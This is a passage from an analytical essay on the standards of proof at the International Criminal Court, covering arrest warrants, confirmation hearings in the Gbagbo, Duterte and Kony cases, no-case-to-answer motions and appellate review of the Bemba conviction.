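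Litigation since then has concerned jurisdiction, not the strength of the evidence. Israel has not joined the Statute and disputes that Palestine's membership gives the Court jurisdiction. In April 2025 the Appeals Chamber ruled that the Pre-Trial Chamber had not dealt properly with Israel's arguments and told it to reconsider them (JURIST's *ICC appeals court orders pretrial chamber to reconsider Israel’s jurisdictional challenge* (2025)). Israel asked the judges to withdraw the warrants in the meantime, and in July they refused (The New Arab's *ICC judges reject Israel's request to withdraw Netanyahu arrest warrant*). In October they refused Israel permission to appeal that decision, and they had not yet ruled on jurisdiction (L'Orient Today's *ICC rejects Israel appeal bid over arrest warrants*). The judges had withdrawn Deif's warrant in February 2025, after credible reports of his death.

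### Is the threshold too vague?

Ramsden and Chung (2015), in *Reasonable grounds to believe*, call the threshold "unreasonably unclear", and much supports their view. The Appeals Chamber explained in 2010 what the Pre-Trial Chamber had got wrong, but as Mohamed pointed out, it did not define reasonable grounds or give a test for them. It said that "substantial grounds" is a higher standard, but not how much higher. Judges also have no guidance on how far-fetched a reasonable inference may be. Legal standards usually become clearer as opposing lawyers argue about them and courts publish their reasons. At the warrant stage there is no opposing lawyer, and in the Gaza cases the reasons are also confidential.

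Under the al-Bashir judgment, a Prosecutor does not have to rule out every innocent explanation, but does need enough facts or information to satisfy an objective observer. A hunch or a bare accusation is not enough. Hall and Ryngaert accept that the phrase "leaves room for interpretation", but point out that most legal systems use it. National judges issue warrants on similar wording every day without an exact definition.

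This reply works for cases clearly above or below the threshold but is weaker for those in between. A mistake there can be serious, since a suspect may spend months in detention before the hearing on whether there will be a trial. Judges could reduce the uncertainty without a new definition by publishing at least a summary of why they accepted one alleged crime and refused another. Without the reasoning they published in the al-Bashir case, nobody outside the Court could have seen that the majority was applying the wrong standard.

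### Is it too low for a head of state?

The Gaza warrants also prompted the opposite complaint, that the threshold is clear enough but too easy to meet when the suspect runs a country. Just Security's *Does the Int’l Criminal Court Impose Too Low a Standard of Proof* accepts, for the sake of argument, that heads of state have no immunity before the Court, but points out that a warrant does damage long before anyone has proved a crime. The suspect can no longer travel freely to meet other leaders, and the Court's 124 member states are obliged to arrest him or her. To join the committee monitoring the ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, France reportedly had to back away from a statement that it would carry out the Netanyahu warrant. Russia said that arresting President Vladimir Putin, for whom the Court had also issued a warrant, would be a declaration of war. States like Israel and Russia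 never joined the Court, so unlike its members, they never agreed to the low standard.

Article 58 gives judges no way to take these drawbacks into account. But a higher standard for heads of state would be hardest to meet where leaders have the most power over the evidence. In the al-Bashir appeal, the Prosecutor cited public reports that Sudanese forces had attacked and tortured people they suspected of cooperating with him. He argued that having to prove more before an arrest could put witnesses in danger. A higher standard for sitting presidents would have let al-Bashir benefit from his forces' ability to silence witnesses. It would also require amending the Statute, since article 58 sets the same standard for everyone.

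The Prosecutor can apply a stricter standard without an amendment. Karim Khan, who applied for the Gaza warrants, has said that he seeks a warrant only if there is a realistic prospect of conviction. This test is more demanding because he has to consider how the evidence would hold up at trial. It is also voluntary, and his announcement of the applications mentioned only reasonable grounds. He had appointed a panel of outside experts to review the evidence, but asked them only whether it met that lower standard.

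## How much evidence does it take to send a case to trial?

After an arrest, judges hold a confirmation hearing under article 61 of the Rome Statute to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. For each charge, they ask whether there is "sufficient evidence to establish substantial grounds to believe" that the person committed the crime. This wording leaves unclear how strong the evidence must be and whether the Prosecutor should have finished collecting it by the hearing. The judges disagreed on the second question in the case of Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire.

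### From the first appearance to the decision

At the first appearance, the judges make sure that the suspect knows the accusations and his or her rights, and they set a date for the hearing. Rodrigo Duterte first appeared on 14 March 2025. The later steps in his case, listed in the ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), followed the usual order.

The Prosecutor must deliver a charging document and a list of evidence at least thirty days before the hearing. The charging document sets out the facts, the crimes they amount to under the Statute, and how the suspect took part in them. In Duterte's case, the Prosecutor filed the document and the list in early July 2025, then filed a brief explaining the case two weeks later. In September, the two sides submitted a statement of agreed facts, and the defence filed its own list of evidence.

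The Prosecutor must also show the defence the evidence he or she will use at the hearing. The drafters of the Court's rules disagreed about how much more to require. According to the War Crimes Research Office's *The Confirmation of Charges Process at the International Criminal Court*, France wanted both sides to finish all disclosure at this stage, so that arguments about it would not interrupt the trial. A British delegate, Peter Lewis, replied that this would take a lot of time and hold up the "straightforward task" of checking whether the evidence was sufficient. His view prevailed, and the Statute provides only that the judges "may issue orders" on disclosure. Some chambers have nevertheless made the Prosecutor hand over, before the hearing, everything that might help the defence.

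The hearing is short by the Court's standards. Gbagbo's took ten days in February 2013, and Duterte's took less than a week in February 2026. The judges usually read witness statements instead of hearing the witnesses. In Duterte's case, lawyers spoke for 539 victims, and Duterte did not attend after the judges let him waive his right to be there. After the hearing, the judges have sixty days to choose between three outcomes for each charge.

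| Outcome | When the judges choose it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The evidence meets the standard | The suspect goes to trial on the charge |
| Decline | The evidence is insufficient | There is no trial on the charge, but the Prosecutor may bring it again with additional evidence |
| Adjourn | The evidence falls short but is not hopeless, or it seems to show a different crime | The judges ask the Prosecutor to consider providing more evidence, investigating further or amending the charge |

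An adjournment is unusual because it gives the Prosecutor a second attempt after the judges have found the evidence insufficient. Meanwhile, the suspect waits, often in detention. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a regulator kept its training run paused while looking for better evidence of danger.

### "Concrete and tangible proof"

Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers, was the first suspect to have a confirmation hearing. In January 2007 a Pre-Trial Chamber confirmed the charges against him and explained what "substantial grounds" required. The Prosecutor had to offer "concrete and tangible proof demonstrating a clear line of reasoning" behind the specific allegations. The judges would scrutinise all the evidence and ask whether they were "thoroughly satisfied" that the allegations were strong enough for a trial. Two years later, in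 the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of Congo, another chamber defined "substantial" as "solid", "material", "well built" and "real" as opposed to "imaginary".

Under the Lubanga test, the Prosecutor must present tangible evidence, such as a witness statement, a document or a photograph, and show the reasoning that leads from it to each part of the charge. The written order and the drivers' accounts were enough to arrest the invented governor, although they fitted an evacuation as well as an expulsion. To send him to trial, the Prosecutor would probably need evidence that pointed specifically to expulsion, such as a statement from an aide who had heard him promise the empty houses to settlers. The judges might still confirm the charge if the defence replied that the aide had misheard or was lying.

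Pre-Trial Chambers have repeated the Lubanga formula ever since, and the judges in the Duterte decision of 23 April 2026 still used it as the test, in slightly looser wording. They kept the requirement that the charges go "beyond mere theory or suspicion". But they wrote that the reasoning must support "the charges", where the Lubanga judges had written of "specific allegations", and they left out the phrase "thoroughly satisfied". They gave no reason for these changes, which may be accidents of drafting.

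The formula is incomplete as a definition because it describes what a good case looks like but doesn't specify how confident the judges must be that the case is true. This matters most when both sides have concrete proof and a clear line of reasoning.

### Witnesses whom the judges have not seen

In December 2011 a Pre-Trial Chamber declined to confirm any charge against Callixte Mbarushimana, a Rwandan rebel official living in France. The Prosecutor had accused him of contributing to crimes in eastern Congo. The Prosecutor appealed, arguing that the judges should have let the trial resolve contradictions in the evidence and doubts about witnesses.

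The Appeals Chamber disagreed on 30 May 2012. In a passage that the ICC's Duterte decision quotes, it held that a Pre-Trial Chamber may evaluate "ambiguities, inconsistencies and contradictions in the evidence", as well as doubts about a witness's credibility. Otherwise a case could go to trial even though its evidence was "riddled" with such problems. But it also warned that when judges have only the papers, their findings on credibility are "necessarily presumptive", and that they should take "great care" before finding that a witness is or is not credible.

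These two instructions are in tension, though judges can follow both. Judges can spot some flaws from written statements alone. If one statement puts a commander at a roadblock at noon and another puts him in the capital, 300 kilometres away, at the same time, at least one is wrong. The judges cannot easily tell which witness is mistaken, or whether someone is lying, without hearing both answer questions. But if the charge depends on his being at the roadblock and no other evidence supports that, they can decline to confirm the charge without deciding whether anyone lied.

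Judges have left most disputes about credibility to the trial. Gbagbo's lawyers challenged many items of evidence, including witness statements. According to the ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Laurent Gbagbo* (2014), the judges settled these challenges in only "a few instances".

Duterte's lawyers objected to hearsay, and to statements by confessed killers who had agreements with the Prosecutor that their own words would not be used against them at the Court. The judges refused to rule out either kind of evidence. They said that hearsay may deserve less weight but is not automatically worthless, and that taking part in the crimes does not by itself make a witness unreliable. They also pointed out that a witness who knowingly lies loses the protection of the agreement, but that happens only if someone discovers the lie. An insider who wants to stay on good terms with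 the Prosecutor also has a motive to say what the Prosecutor hopes to hear. The judges said they would weigh such evidence case by case, though a trial court can test it much better.

### The Gbagbo adjournment

Gbagbo came to The Hague in November 2011, after months of violence over a disputed presidential election. International Justice Monitor's *ICC Will Try Gbagbo for Crimes Against Humanity* reports at least 3,000 civilian deaths. The Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, charged him with crimes against humanity in four incidents in Abidjan, the country's largest city: attacks linked to demonstrations at the state broadcaster, an attack on a women's march, the shelling of a market, and violence in the district of Yopougon.

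For these acts to count as crimes against humanity, the prosecutor had to show that they were part of a wider attack on civilians, carried out under a policy. She relied on the four incidents and 41 others. The hearing ended on 28 February 2013. On 3 June, two of the three judges, Hans-Peter Kaul and Christine Van den Wyngaert, adjourned the case because the evidence appeared insufficient.

The judges explained why in the ICC's *Decision adjourning the hearing on the confirmation of charges* (2013). For most of the 45 incidents, the only evidence was anonymous hearsay in press articles and in reports by the UN and non-governmental organisations. The defence could not investigate these sources, and the judges could not tell how far to trust them. More reports did not solve the problem, because two reports might rely on the same unnamed person, and the judges thought they were not allowed to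 speculate about whether they did.

The majority considered an anonymous witness statement less of a problem than a newspaper article, because the judges know who the witness is and can expect him or her to testify at trial. Nobody will learn more about the article's source unless investigators look into it. The majority preferred forensic evidence with an unbroken chain of custody, and witnesses who described what they had seen themselves.

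The higher threshold for charges made a practical difference in this case. The Kenya investigation had opened three years earlier largely on reports by non-governmental organisations. Judges Kaul and Van den Wyngaert now accepted such reports as a "useful introduction" to a conflict, but usually not as a substitute for the evidence that charges require.

The majority also found that many incidents were described only in summary, so it could not tell whether the perpetrators had acted under a policy. It lacked a full picture of how the various pro-Gbagbo forces were connected and what the armed groups on the other side were doing. The opposing groups' actions matter because someone killed during a firefight may not have been the victim of a planned attack on civilians.

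In the most disputed passage, the judges wrote that they had to assume the Prosecutor had presented "her strongest possible case based on a largely completed investigation". They relied on a remark in the Mbarushimana appeal judgment that the investigation "should largely be completed" by the time of the hearing. Otherwise the defence might face a quite different case at trial, and the trial might start late.

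The judges did not decline the charges outright because they acknowledged that earlier decisions might have seemed more forgiving about hearsay, so Bensouda might have thought that she could keep some evidence back or finish her investigation later. Out of fairness to her, they gave her until mid-November to submit amended charges and evidence, along with a long list of questions. They asked who had adopted the policy and at which meetings, which group had carried out each incident, and who the victims were. They also asked whether there was forensic evidence of who had fired on the women's march and who had shelled the market.

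Gbagbo had already been in the Court's custody for a year and a half. The majority decided that a limited extension would not violate his right to a trial without undue delay. It cited the seriousness of the charges and the complexity of the case, and noted that medical examinations had taken up some of the time after his lawyers questioned his fitness to take part.

Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi, the presiding judge, dissented. According to the ICC's press release, she disagreed with the majority about the role of pre-trial judges, the standard of proof and the applicable law, and so rejected the terms of its request to the Prosecutor. In 2011, when the Court authorised the Côte d'Ivoire investigation, she had already argued that judges should not repeat the Prosecutor's work. In its statement *ICC postpones decision on former Ivorian president's trial*, the human rights organisation REDRESS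 called for more clarity about the standard of proof for a full trial.

### The appeal

In *OTP Statement on Confirmation of Charges hearing in Laurent Gbagbo case* (2013), the ICC Office of the Prosecutor announced that it would seek to appeal on three issues: the standard of proof, whether each incident had to meet it, and whether judges could order the Prosecutor to amend the facts in her charges. A party needs the Pre-Trial Chamber's permission for such an appeal. The same majority gave permission only for the issue about the incidents, and Fernández de Gurmendi dissented again.

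Bensouda argued before the Appeals Chamber that only the four charged incidents had to meet the standard. The other 41, she said, were "subsidiary" facts from which the judges could infer a wider attack. Gbagbo's lawyers answered that she was trying to make up for poor evidence with a large number of incidents, and that an incident she could not prove was not evidence of anything.

On 16 December 2013, the International Criminal Court's Appeals Chamber unanimously upheld the adjournment. The charging document had presented all 45 incidents as parts of the attack without distinguishing between them, so Bensouda could not draw a distinction later. But the Appeals Chamber interpreted the adjournment decision as less demanding than she had. As it understood the decision, the Pre-Trial Chamber's majority required proof of a "sufficient number" of incidents, not all 45. It left the Pre-Trial Chamber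 to decide how many that was.

She also argued that the majority was wrong to expect a largely complete investigation and her strongest possible case. The Appeals Chamber declined to consider this argument because she did not have permission to appeal on that point. It therefore did not endorse what the majority had said about the investigation when it dismissed the appeal.

Bensouda filed amended charges in January 2014, and the same three judges confirmed them by majority on 12 June. This time Kaul joined Fernández de Gurmendi in the majority, and Van den Wyngaert dissented. Her opinion (ICC, 2014) refers back to the adjournment decision's passages on anonymous hearsay.

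### Strength or completeness?

The adjournment is better read as an application of the Lubanga test than as a ruling that no case goes to trial until the Prosecutor has finished investigating. Where the majority defined the standard, it gave that test and did not mention the state of the investigation. When it refused permission to appeal on this point, it said that Bensouda had failed to distinguish what the standard is from how she could be expected to meet it.

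The standard for sending a case to trial concerns the strength of the evidence, which is different from the completeness of the investigation. If investigators have spent five years on a case and interviewed everyone they could find, but still have only newspaper articles, their investigation is complete and the charges should fail. If they have worked for six months and already have a video of the shooting, ballistic evidence and the minutes of the meeting where it was ordered, the charges should probably go to trial even though dozens of witnesses remain to be interviewed.

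Whether judges think the Prosecutor's file is complete affects how they interpret gaps in it. A judge who expects the Prosecutor to find more evidence before the trial may forgive a missing link between a president and a militia, but a judge who assumes that the file is already the Prosecutor's best effort has no reason to. The same evidence can therefore pass the Lubanga test before one judge and fail it before the other. By assuming that the file was the Prosecutor's best effort, the majority made the threshold harder to meet in practice, and a Prosecutor who knows about this assumption will do more work before the hearing.

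The War Crimes Research Office objects that the assumption contradicts article 61, which requires "sufficient" evidence and allows the Prosecutor to rely on summaries. The rule on summaries does not settle the matter, because a summary can describe strong evidence too. But "sufficient" is hard to reconcile with "strongest possible", since a Prosecutor who has enough evidence should be free to save the rest for the trial.

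Judges have since put less weight on the idea. In 2014, when the ICC's judges stated the standard for confirming the charges against Gbagbo, they used only the Lubanga formula. The judges in the Duterte case noted that the Prosecutor may still add to and change the evidence after confirmation, until the Trial Chamber's deadline, which implies that the evidence at the confirmation hearing need not be final. Duterte's lawyers had also questioned whether the investigation was fair and objective, but the judges did not address this because the lawyers had mentioned it only in their opening remarks and asked for no remedy. It therefore remains open whether a badly run investigation could defeat a charge otherwise supported by enough evidence.

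In the Duterte decision, the judges were also less strict about individual incidents. The Prosecutor had listed 49 of them, with 78 victims, as examples of a much larger number of killings. The defence wanted the judges to test every one and to make the Prosecutor get their permission before adding others. The judges held that when the crimes are numerous and the suspect is far from the scene, the charges may define a period, an area and the groups involved, and use incidents as illustrations. If the Prosecutor later finds another killing that fits this description, he can add it without a new confirmation decision, as long as he notifies the defence. The standard of proof is unchanged, but the Prosecutor has to settle fewer facts before the trial.

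### A trial before the trial

By October 2015, when the War Crimes Research Office published its assessment, the Court had held twelve confirmation hearings. Decisions came an average of more than fourteen months after the suspect's first appearance. The quickest took more than seven months and the slowest more than two and a half years. The drafters had not wanted a "mini-trial", but the office argued that the Court had created something close to one, with long disputes over disclosure and decisions that assess the evidence in detail. The office worried that such decisions might prejudge guilt. It also found some of the effort wasteful, because trial judges can later change the legal classification of the facts.

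It proposed that the Court finish confirmation within ninety days of the first appearance, unless circumstances were exceptional. The Prosecutor would have thirty days to file the charges, the defence thirty to answer in writing, and the judges thirty to decide. Any hearing would be short and without witnesses. The Prosecutor would not have to hand over evidence that might help the defence until the charges were confirmed.

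The argument for a fuller procedure is that going to trial on bad charges harms the suspect. The judges in the Gbagbo and Duterte cases described confirmation as protection against wrongful accusations, and the Gbagbo judges added that it keeps the Court from holding trials it should not hold. The War Crimes Research Office accepts that confirmation has spared some suspects a trial, but considers those cases so weak that a much shorter procedure would have stopped them too.

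That is plausible, but it is easier to say in hindsight. In the Gbagbo case, the judges saw how much depended on anonymous sources only after checking the evidence for the allegations in 45 incidents. A thirty-day review might have caught this, or the reviewers might have been swayed by the number of reports. The weakest part of the proposal is holding back evidence that helps the defence. The office argued that no case had yet failed because of such evidence, only because the Prosecutor's own was insufficient. But the Prosecutor's evidence can look insufficient because a document casts doubt on a witness.

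The criticism of the delays is stronger, though the judges' thoroughness caused only some of them. Gbagbo's hearing slipped from June 2012 to February 2013, first because his lawyers said they lacked the resources to prepare and then because of questions about his health. Duterte's hearing slipped by five months. His lawyers said he was unfit and asked for an indefinite adjournment, which the judges refused after a panel of experts examined him. The decision in his case came just over thirteen months after his first appearance, close to the old average. The health problems of elderly former presidents might also have counted as exceptional circumstances under a ninety-day rule.

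The Duterte decision, at 50 pages, is shorter than the 131-page decision that sent Gbagbo to trial. The Duterte judges said they wanted to keep unnecessary detail out of the charges, because only a trial court with all the evidence can settle such detail. This partly addresses the worry about prejudging guilt.

### Joseph Kony

On 6 November 2025 a Pre-Trial Chamber confirmed charges against Joseph Kony in his absence. Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, had been a fugitive from the Court since 2005. Article 61(2)(b) allows a hearing without a fugitive suspect only after the Court has taken all reasonable steps to bring the suspect before it and to inform them of the charges and the hearing. A lawyer may represent the suspect if the judges think the interests of justice require it.

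The standard of proof is the same when the suspect is absent, since article 61(7) makes no exception. ICC judges in the Duterte case cited the Kony decision when they explained the purpose of confirmation and why charges covering large numbers of crimes may be broad. But the defence is in a much worse position. Kony's lawyers could look for contradictions in the Prosecutor's documents, but they could not ask him where he had been on a given day, whether a recorded voice was his, or who might support his account. Duterte also missed his hearing, but by choice, and he could tell his lawyers what to say.

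Confirming charges in the suspect's absence still filters out charges without enough evidence. It protects the suspect less well, because evidence that he could have explained may go unanswered. The Rules of Procedure and Evidence make some allowance for this. If Kony is arrested, his case goes to a Trial Chamber without another confirmation hearing, but he may ask that chamber to refer particular issues back to the pre-trial judges. Skipping a second hearing could save the months that other suspects have spent waiting for a decision. Kony cannot be tried until he is arrested, because article 63 of the Statute requires the accused to be present at trial.

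## How much evidence does it take to convict?

Once a Pre-Trial Chamber has confirmed the charges, a Trial Chamber hears the witnesses and decides whether the accused is guilty. Under article 66 of the Rome Statute, the judges must presume the accused innocent until the Prosecutor proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The burden of proof matters most when a trial ends without a clear answer. The judges must acquit if the Prosecutor's evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, even if the accused has said nothing and called no witnesses. Article 74 requires the judges to try to reach a unanimous decision, but two of the three can convict, so a person can go to prison even if one judge found reasonable doubt.

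### What the Prosecutor has to prove

Only some of the facts that come up at a trial have to meet this standard. According to the ICC's *Judgment in the appeal of the Prosecutor against Trial Chamber I's decision* (2021), it applies to the findings "that underpin the charges and upon which a conviction depends". These are the elements of the crime and the mode of liability, which is the way the accused is legally responsible for the crime, such as by ordering it or by failing to stop subordinates from committing it.

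In the invented case of the colonel whose brigade killed two hundred villagers, the Prosecutor has to prove the attack on civilians and every condition of a commander's responsibility. She does not have to prove which road the brigade took to the village, unless one of these points depends on it. But if the judges are sure of everything except the colonel's control over the soldiers, they cannot convict him as their commander.

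The judges weigh all the evidence on each point together. A radio log with an uncertain time and testimony from a deputy with a poor memory may each prove little, but they may be convincing together if they independently describe the same order.

A conviction can also rest on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which the judges infer a disputed fact. The judges must be sure of the underlying facts, and guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion from them. The al-Bashir judges wrongly applied this "only reasonable conclusion" test to an arrest warrant. The appeal judgment cites a Madrid court that also expects trial judges to explain how the inference follows logically from the proven facts, so that others can check it.

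### Firmly convinced

The Statute does not define reasonable doubt, and judges come to The Hague with different ideas of it. In common-law countries such as England, the prosecution must prove each element of the charge to an external standard. The defence lawyer Karnavas explains in *Making Sense of the Standard & Burden of Proof in Hybrid Courts* that judges in civil-law countries such as France look for the truth themselves and rely on their "intimate conviction". Before a French criminal court deliberates, its president reads out a text that reduces the judges' and jurors' whole task to deciding whether they are inwardly convinced.

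Under Article 66(3), judges must be "convinced" of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a test that combines the two traditions. Courts elsewhere have tried to put the standard into everyday words. *Separate Concurring Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* (2021) quotes an English ruling that jurors must be "sure" and an American instruction that they must be "firmly convinced". Neither phrase requires absolute certainty, which no court could reach about events years ago in another country.

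The case of Mathieu Ngudjolo, a Congolese militia leader, raised the difference between proof beyond reasonable doubt and certainty. The trial judges acquitted him because the evidence also allowed inferences inconsistent with guilt. The Prosecutor appealed, arguing that these inferences were hypothetical and had no basis in evidence, logic or common sense. By accepting them, she said, the judges had in effect demanded certainty.

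Her distinction is sound, and the hypothetical governor who bused a minority out of a border town illustrates it. The strongest evidence against him was a letter, apparently written before the buses left, that promised the empty houses to settlers. His lawyers might suggest that someone forged it. If nothing about the letter looks wrong and nobody had a motive to forge it, that doubt is merely conceivable. But if the letter was postmarked a week after the buses left, the judges have a reasonable doubt, because he may have evacuated the town in good faith and decided to give away the houses later.

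The Prosecutor lost the appeal despite this distinction. She argued that the trial judges had applied the wrong standard, which is an error of law. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh but are much slower to overturn findings of fact. In April 2015 the Appeals Chamber held that, to the extent she was challenging the trial judges' findings of fact, it had to review her arguments as alleged errors of fact. Eboe-Osuji regards her argument as a way around the deference given to such findings, and this view has some merit. Judges who accept a far-fetched doubt may have misunderstood the standard, or understood it but misjudged the evidence, and an appeal court can seldom tell which without going through the evidence.

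### Halfway through the trial

After the Prosecutor finishes presenting evidence, the defence may file a "no case to answer" motion, which asks the judges to end the trial because that evidence could not support a conviction even if the defence offered nothing in reply. If the judges grant the motion, they normally acquit the accused. Otherwise the trial continues, and the defence can present its own evidence.

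Judge Geoffrey Henderson, who sat on the Gbagbo trial, argued that the procedure follows from the burden of proof. Evidence that the accused presents can help convict him. If the Prosecutor has not produced enough evidence, Henderson argued, continuing the trial in the hope that the accused will supply the rest would be incompatible with the presumption of innocence.

The Statute does not mention such motions. The Appeals Chamber has based them on trial judges' general power to rule on "any other relevant matters", and judges may decide whether to allow them. The procedure comes from common-law countries, where a judge has to decide whether there is anything for the jury to consider. Karnavas writes that it made little sense to civil-law judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who expected to evaluate the evidence once, at the end. In December 2004 the tribunal changed its rule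 so that judges would acquit at this point only if there was "no evidence capable of supporting a conviction". Karnavas thinks the change made the motions a pointless repetition of the earlier review of the indictment.

### Ruto and Sang

The trial of William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president, and Joshua Sang ended on such a motion on 5 April 2016. The judges had started from the traditional rule of taking the Prosecutor's evidence "at its highest", which meant assuming that witnesses were telling the truth unless their evidence was "incapable of belief" on any reasonable view. Two of the three judges, Robert Fremr and Chile Eboe-Osuji, later decided that it made little sense to bar trial judges entirely from assessing the quality of the evidence.

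The Prosecutor's case was weak, which would ordinarily lead to an acquittal. But the judges discharged Ruto and Sang "without prejudice to their prosecution afresh in future". According to Eboe-Osuji, they did so because people had interfered with witnesses, and the Kenyan government's conduct had had the effect of intimidating them. An acquittal would have rewarded the interference and encouraged others to try it. The decision did not require evidence that either man had been behind any of it.

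Outside experts who reviewed the Court in 2020 criticised this outcome because a finding of no case to answer usually leads to an acquittal. Eboe-Osuji replied that they had ignored the reasons. He was defending his own decision, but he is right that the reasons matter. Acquitting someone because witnesses were too frightened to testify would let intimidation decide the case. However, although the two men are still presumed innocent, they do not have an acquittal to protect them from a second trial over a case that the Prosecutor failed to prove, possibly because of other people's crimes.

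### The acquittal of Gbagbo and Blé Goudé

Laurent Gbagbo's trial, joined with that of his former minister Charles Blé Goudé, opened in January 2016, and the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, finished presenting her evidence two years later. In June 2018 the judges told the defence to explain where that evidence was too weak to sustain a conviction. Bensouda asked the judges to clarify which standard they would apply, but Judge Cuno Tarfusser, ruling alone, refused to give more guidance.

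On 15 January 2019 Tarfusser and Henderson acquitted both men of all charges, announcing the result orally and promising reasons later. The third judge, Olga Herrera Carbuccia, objected in her *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herrera Carbuccia to the Chamber's Oral Decision* (2019) both to the acquittal and to a decision "without any reasoning". The reasons followed in July. Justice Info's *Why the ICC acquitted Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé* describes them as a nine-page document with the three judges' separate opinions attached.

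Henderson's analysis ran to almost a thousand pages. He asked whether a reasonable chamber could convict on the evidence, and he thought this required a full review of how good that evidence was. He argued that because pre-trial judges may consider contradictions and doubtful witnesses when they confirm charges, it would be strange if trial judges, who have heard those witnesses in person, had to ignore such problems. His chamber had also let in much material without first ruling on its admissibility, so he could not assume that every item had even minimal value.

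Tarfusser joined in the acquittal and relied on Henderson's analysis of the evidence, but he rejected the "no case to answer" procedure, arguing that the Court had one standard of proof and could end a trial only by conviction or acquittal. The Coalition for the ICC's *Prosecutor v Mr. Gbagbo and Mr. Blé Goudé* notes that he and Henderson both found the evidence "exceptionally weak". Herrera Carbuccia thought that the evidence, "if accepted", was sufficient for a reasonable chamber to convict.

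| | Ruto and Sang, 2016 | Gbagbo and Blé Goudé, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to credibility | At first, accept the evidence unless it is incapable of belief; two judges later allowed some assessment of quality | Review the quality of all the evidence the Prosecutor relied on |
| Result | Discharge without an acquittal | Acquittal on all charges |
| New trial on the same charges | Possible | Ruled out once the appeal failed |

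### Could convict, or has proved?

Bensouda appealed, arguing that the two judges had acquitted without first agreeing on a standard of proof. On 31 March 2021 the Appeals Chamber upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. It held that trial judges should acquit at the halfway point if the Prosecutor's evidence does not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and that they may weigh the credibility of witnesses in deciding this.

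It borrowed one argument for that standard from the Australian judge Harold Glass. A court that applied a lower standard could let a trial continue on evidence that could not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the accused then called no witnesses and asked for a verdict, the court would have to acquit on the same evidence it had ruled could support a conviction.

The Appeals Chamber's reasoning on credibility relied on the fact that the Court has no jury. An English judge who disbelieves a witness generally leaves the question of credibility to the jurors, because they decide it. At the Court, the same three judges rule on the motion and give the final verdict. The judgment quotes Fausto Pocar, a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who saw no point in continuing a trial if the judges deciding the case are not convinced, even if some other judge might be.

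Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza disagreed on almost everything. In the ICC's *Summary of Dissenting Opinion of Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza* (2021), she points out that delegates had proposed the motion when they drafted the Court's rules but had left it out. She did not think trial judges could use a power over procedural matters to decide whether someone was guilty. If they used the motion anyway, she wanted them to apply a lower standard, taking the evidence at its highest and asking whether a reasonable chamber could convict. She would have ordered a new trial. Judge Solomy Bossa also dissented.

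The judges were closer on the standard than their wording suggests. A reasonable chamber can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so Ibáñez's test includes that standard. They differed on whether to assume that the witnesses are truthful and on whose doubt counts. Suppose that in the governor's case there is no letter, and the only evidence of his purpose is an aide's testimony that he heard the governor promise the houses to settlers. Under cross-examination, the aide admits that he told investigators the opposite a year earlier. If the judges take his evidence at its highest, they assume that his testimony in court is true, and the trial continues. If they weigh his credibility, they may decide that nobody could safely convict on his word, and acquit.

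Glass's argument rules out a standard lower than reasonable doubt, but it does not settle that dispute, because it is also consistent with the older approach of the Yugoslavia tribunal. Judges there asked whether a reasonable court could be convinced and left open whether they themselves were, so they could let a trial continue and later acquit on the same evidence without contradicting the earlier ruling. The Appeals Chamber called the contrast between "could convict" and "would convict" a distraction, but it also wrote that evidence is sufficient only when it "has satisfied" the standard, which sounds much more like a verdict.

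Pocar's point about the missing jury is the better reason for the majority's approach. Two more years of trial would be hard to justify if the judges already disbelieve the main witnesses, and Gbagbo had been in custody for more than seven years when he was released in February 2019. But judges who find the evidence strong enough to continue may seem to have made up their minds before the defence has begun. The Appeals Chamber replied that such a ruling covers only the evidence so far, and that a case often looks different once the other side has been heard. It asked trial judges to be careful in what they write about witnesses. The Public International Law and Policy Group's *Gbagbo and Blé Goudé Acquittal* considers the judgment well reasoned and useful guidance for future judges.

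That guidance came too late for Bensouda, whose lawyers had argued the motion in 2018 without knowing which test the judges would use. The Appeals Chamber presumed that the trial judges had agreed on a standard before they acquitted, because nothing clearly proved otherwise. That presumption was generous, because one of the two judges who acquitted had written that the procedure did not belong at the Court.

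### The Bemba reversal

A conviction can also be overturned on appeal. In March 2016 three trial judges unanimously convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba as a commander responsible for his troops' crimes, and they later sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. On 8 June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two.

The reversal started an argument about how closely appeal judges should re-examine findings that trial judges have made beyond reasonable doubt. In the earlier Lubanga appeal, the Appeals Chamber had said it would interfere with a finding only if it could not see how the trial judges could reasonably have reached it. The Bemba majority held that it could also interfere whenever failing to do so might cause a miscarriage of justice. Bensouda protested publicly, and the experts who reviewed the Court in 2020 wrote that the majority had departed from established case law.

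Eboe-Osuji, who was part of that majority, argues that there was little precedent to depart from. Most of the earlier decisions concerned appeals in the middle of a case, for example over detention. Deference does less harm there, because a party who loses can often raise the point again after the verdict. He counts only four appeals against final verdicts that dealt with the question between December 2014 and June 2018, including Bemba's. He also points out that the Statute expressly allows appeals over errors of fact in a final verdict, but has no such provision for appeals during the proceedings.

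The case for deference is that trial judges watch the witnesses for months, while appeal judges mostly read transcripts. The case against it comes from article 66. Under strict deference, an appeal judge who has a serious doubt about guilt after studying the record must still uphold the conviction if he or she accepts that a reasonable colleague might have none. This is easier to accept when the doubt is about whether a witness seemed honest than when it is about what a document proves, since appeal judges can read a document as well as trial judges can.

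In March 2021 all five appeal judges agreed on a middle position in the cases of Gbagbo and Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander. They will not overturn a finding just because they would have decided differently, and they do not retry the case. They may interfere if the trial judges relied on too little evidence, overlooked something relevant or failed to see why it mattered. They also look closely at the trial judges' reasoning when the evidence seems weak or contradictory. They apply the same approach to acquittals, so the deference that helps the Prosecutor defend a conviction also makes it harder for her to overturn an acquittal.

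### Outside a criminal trial

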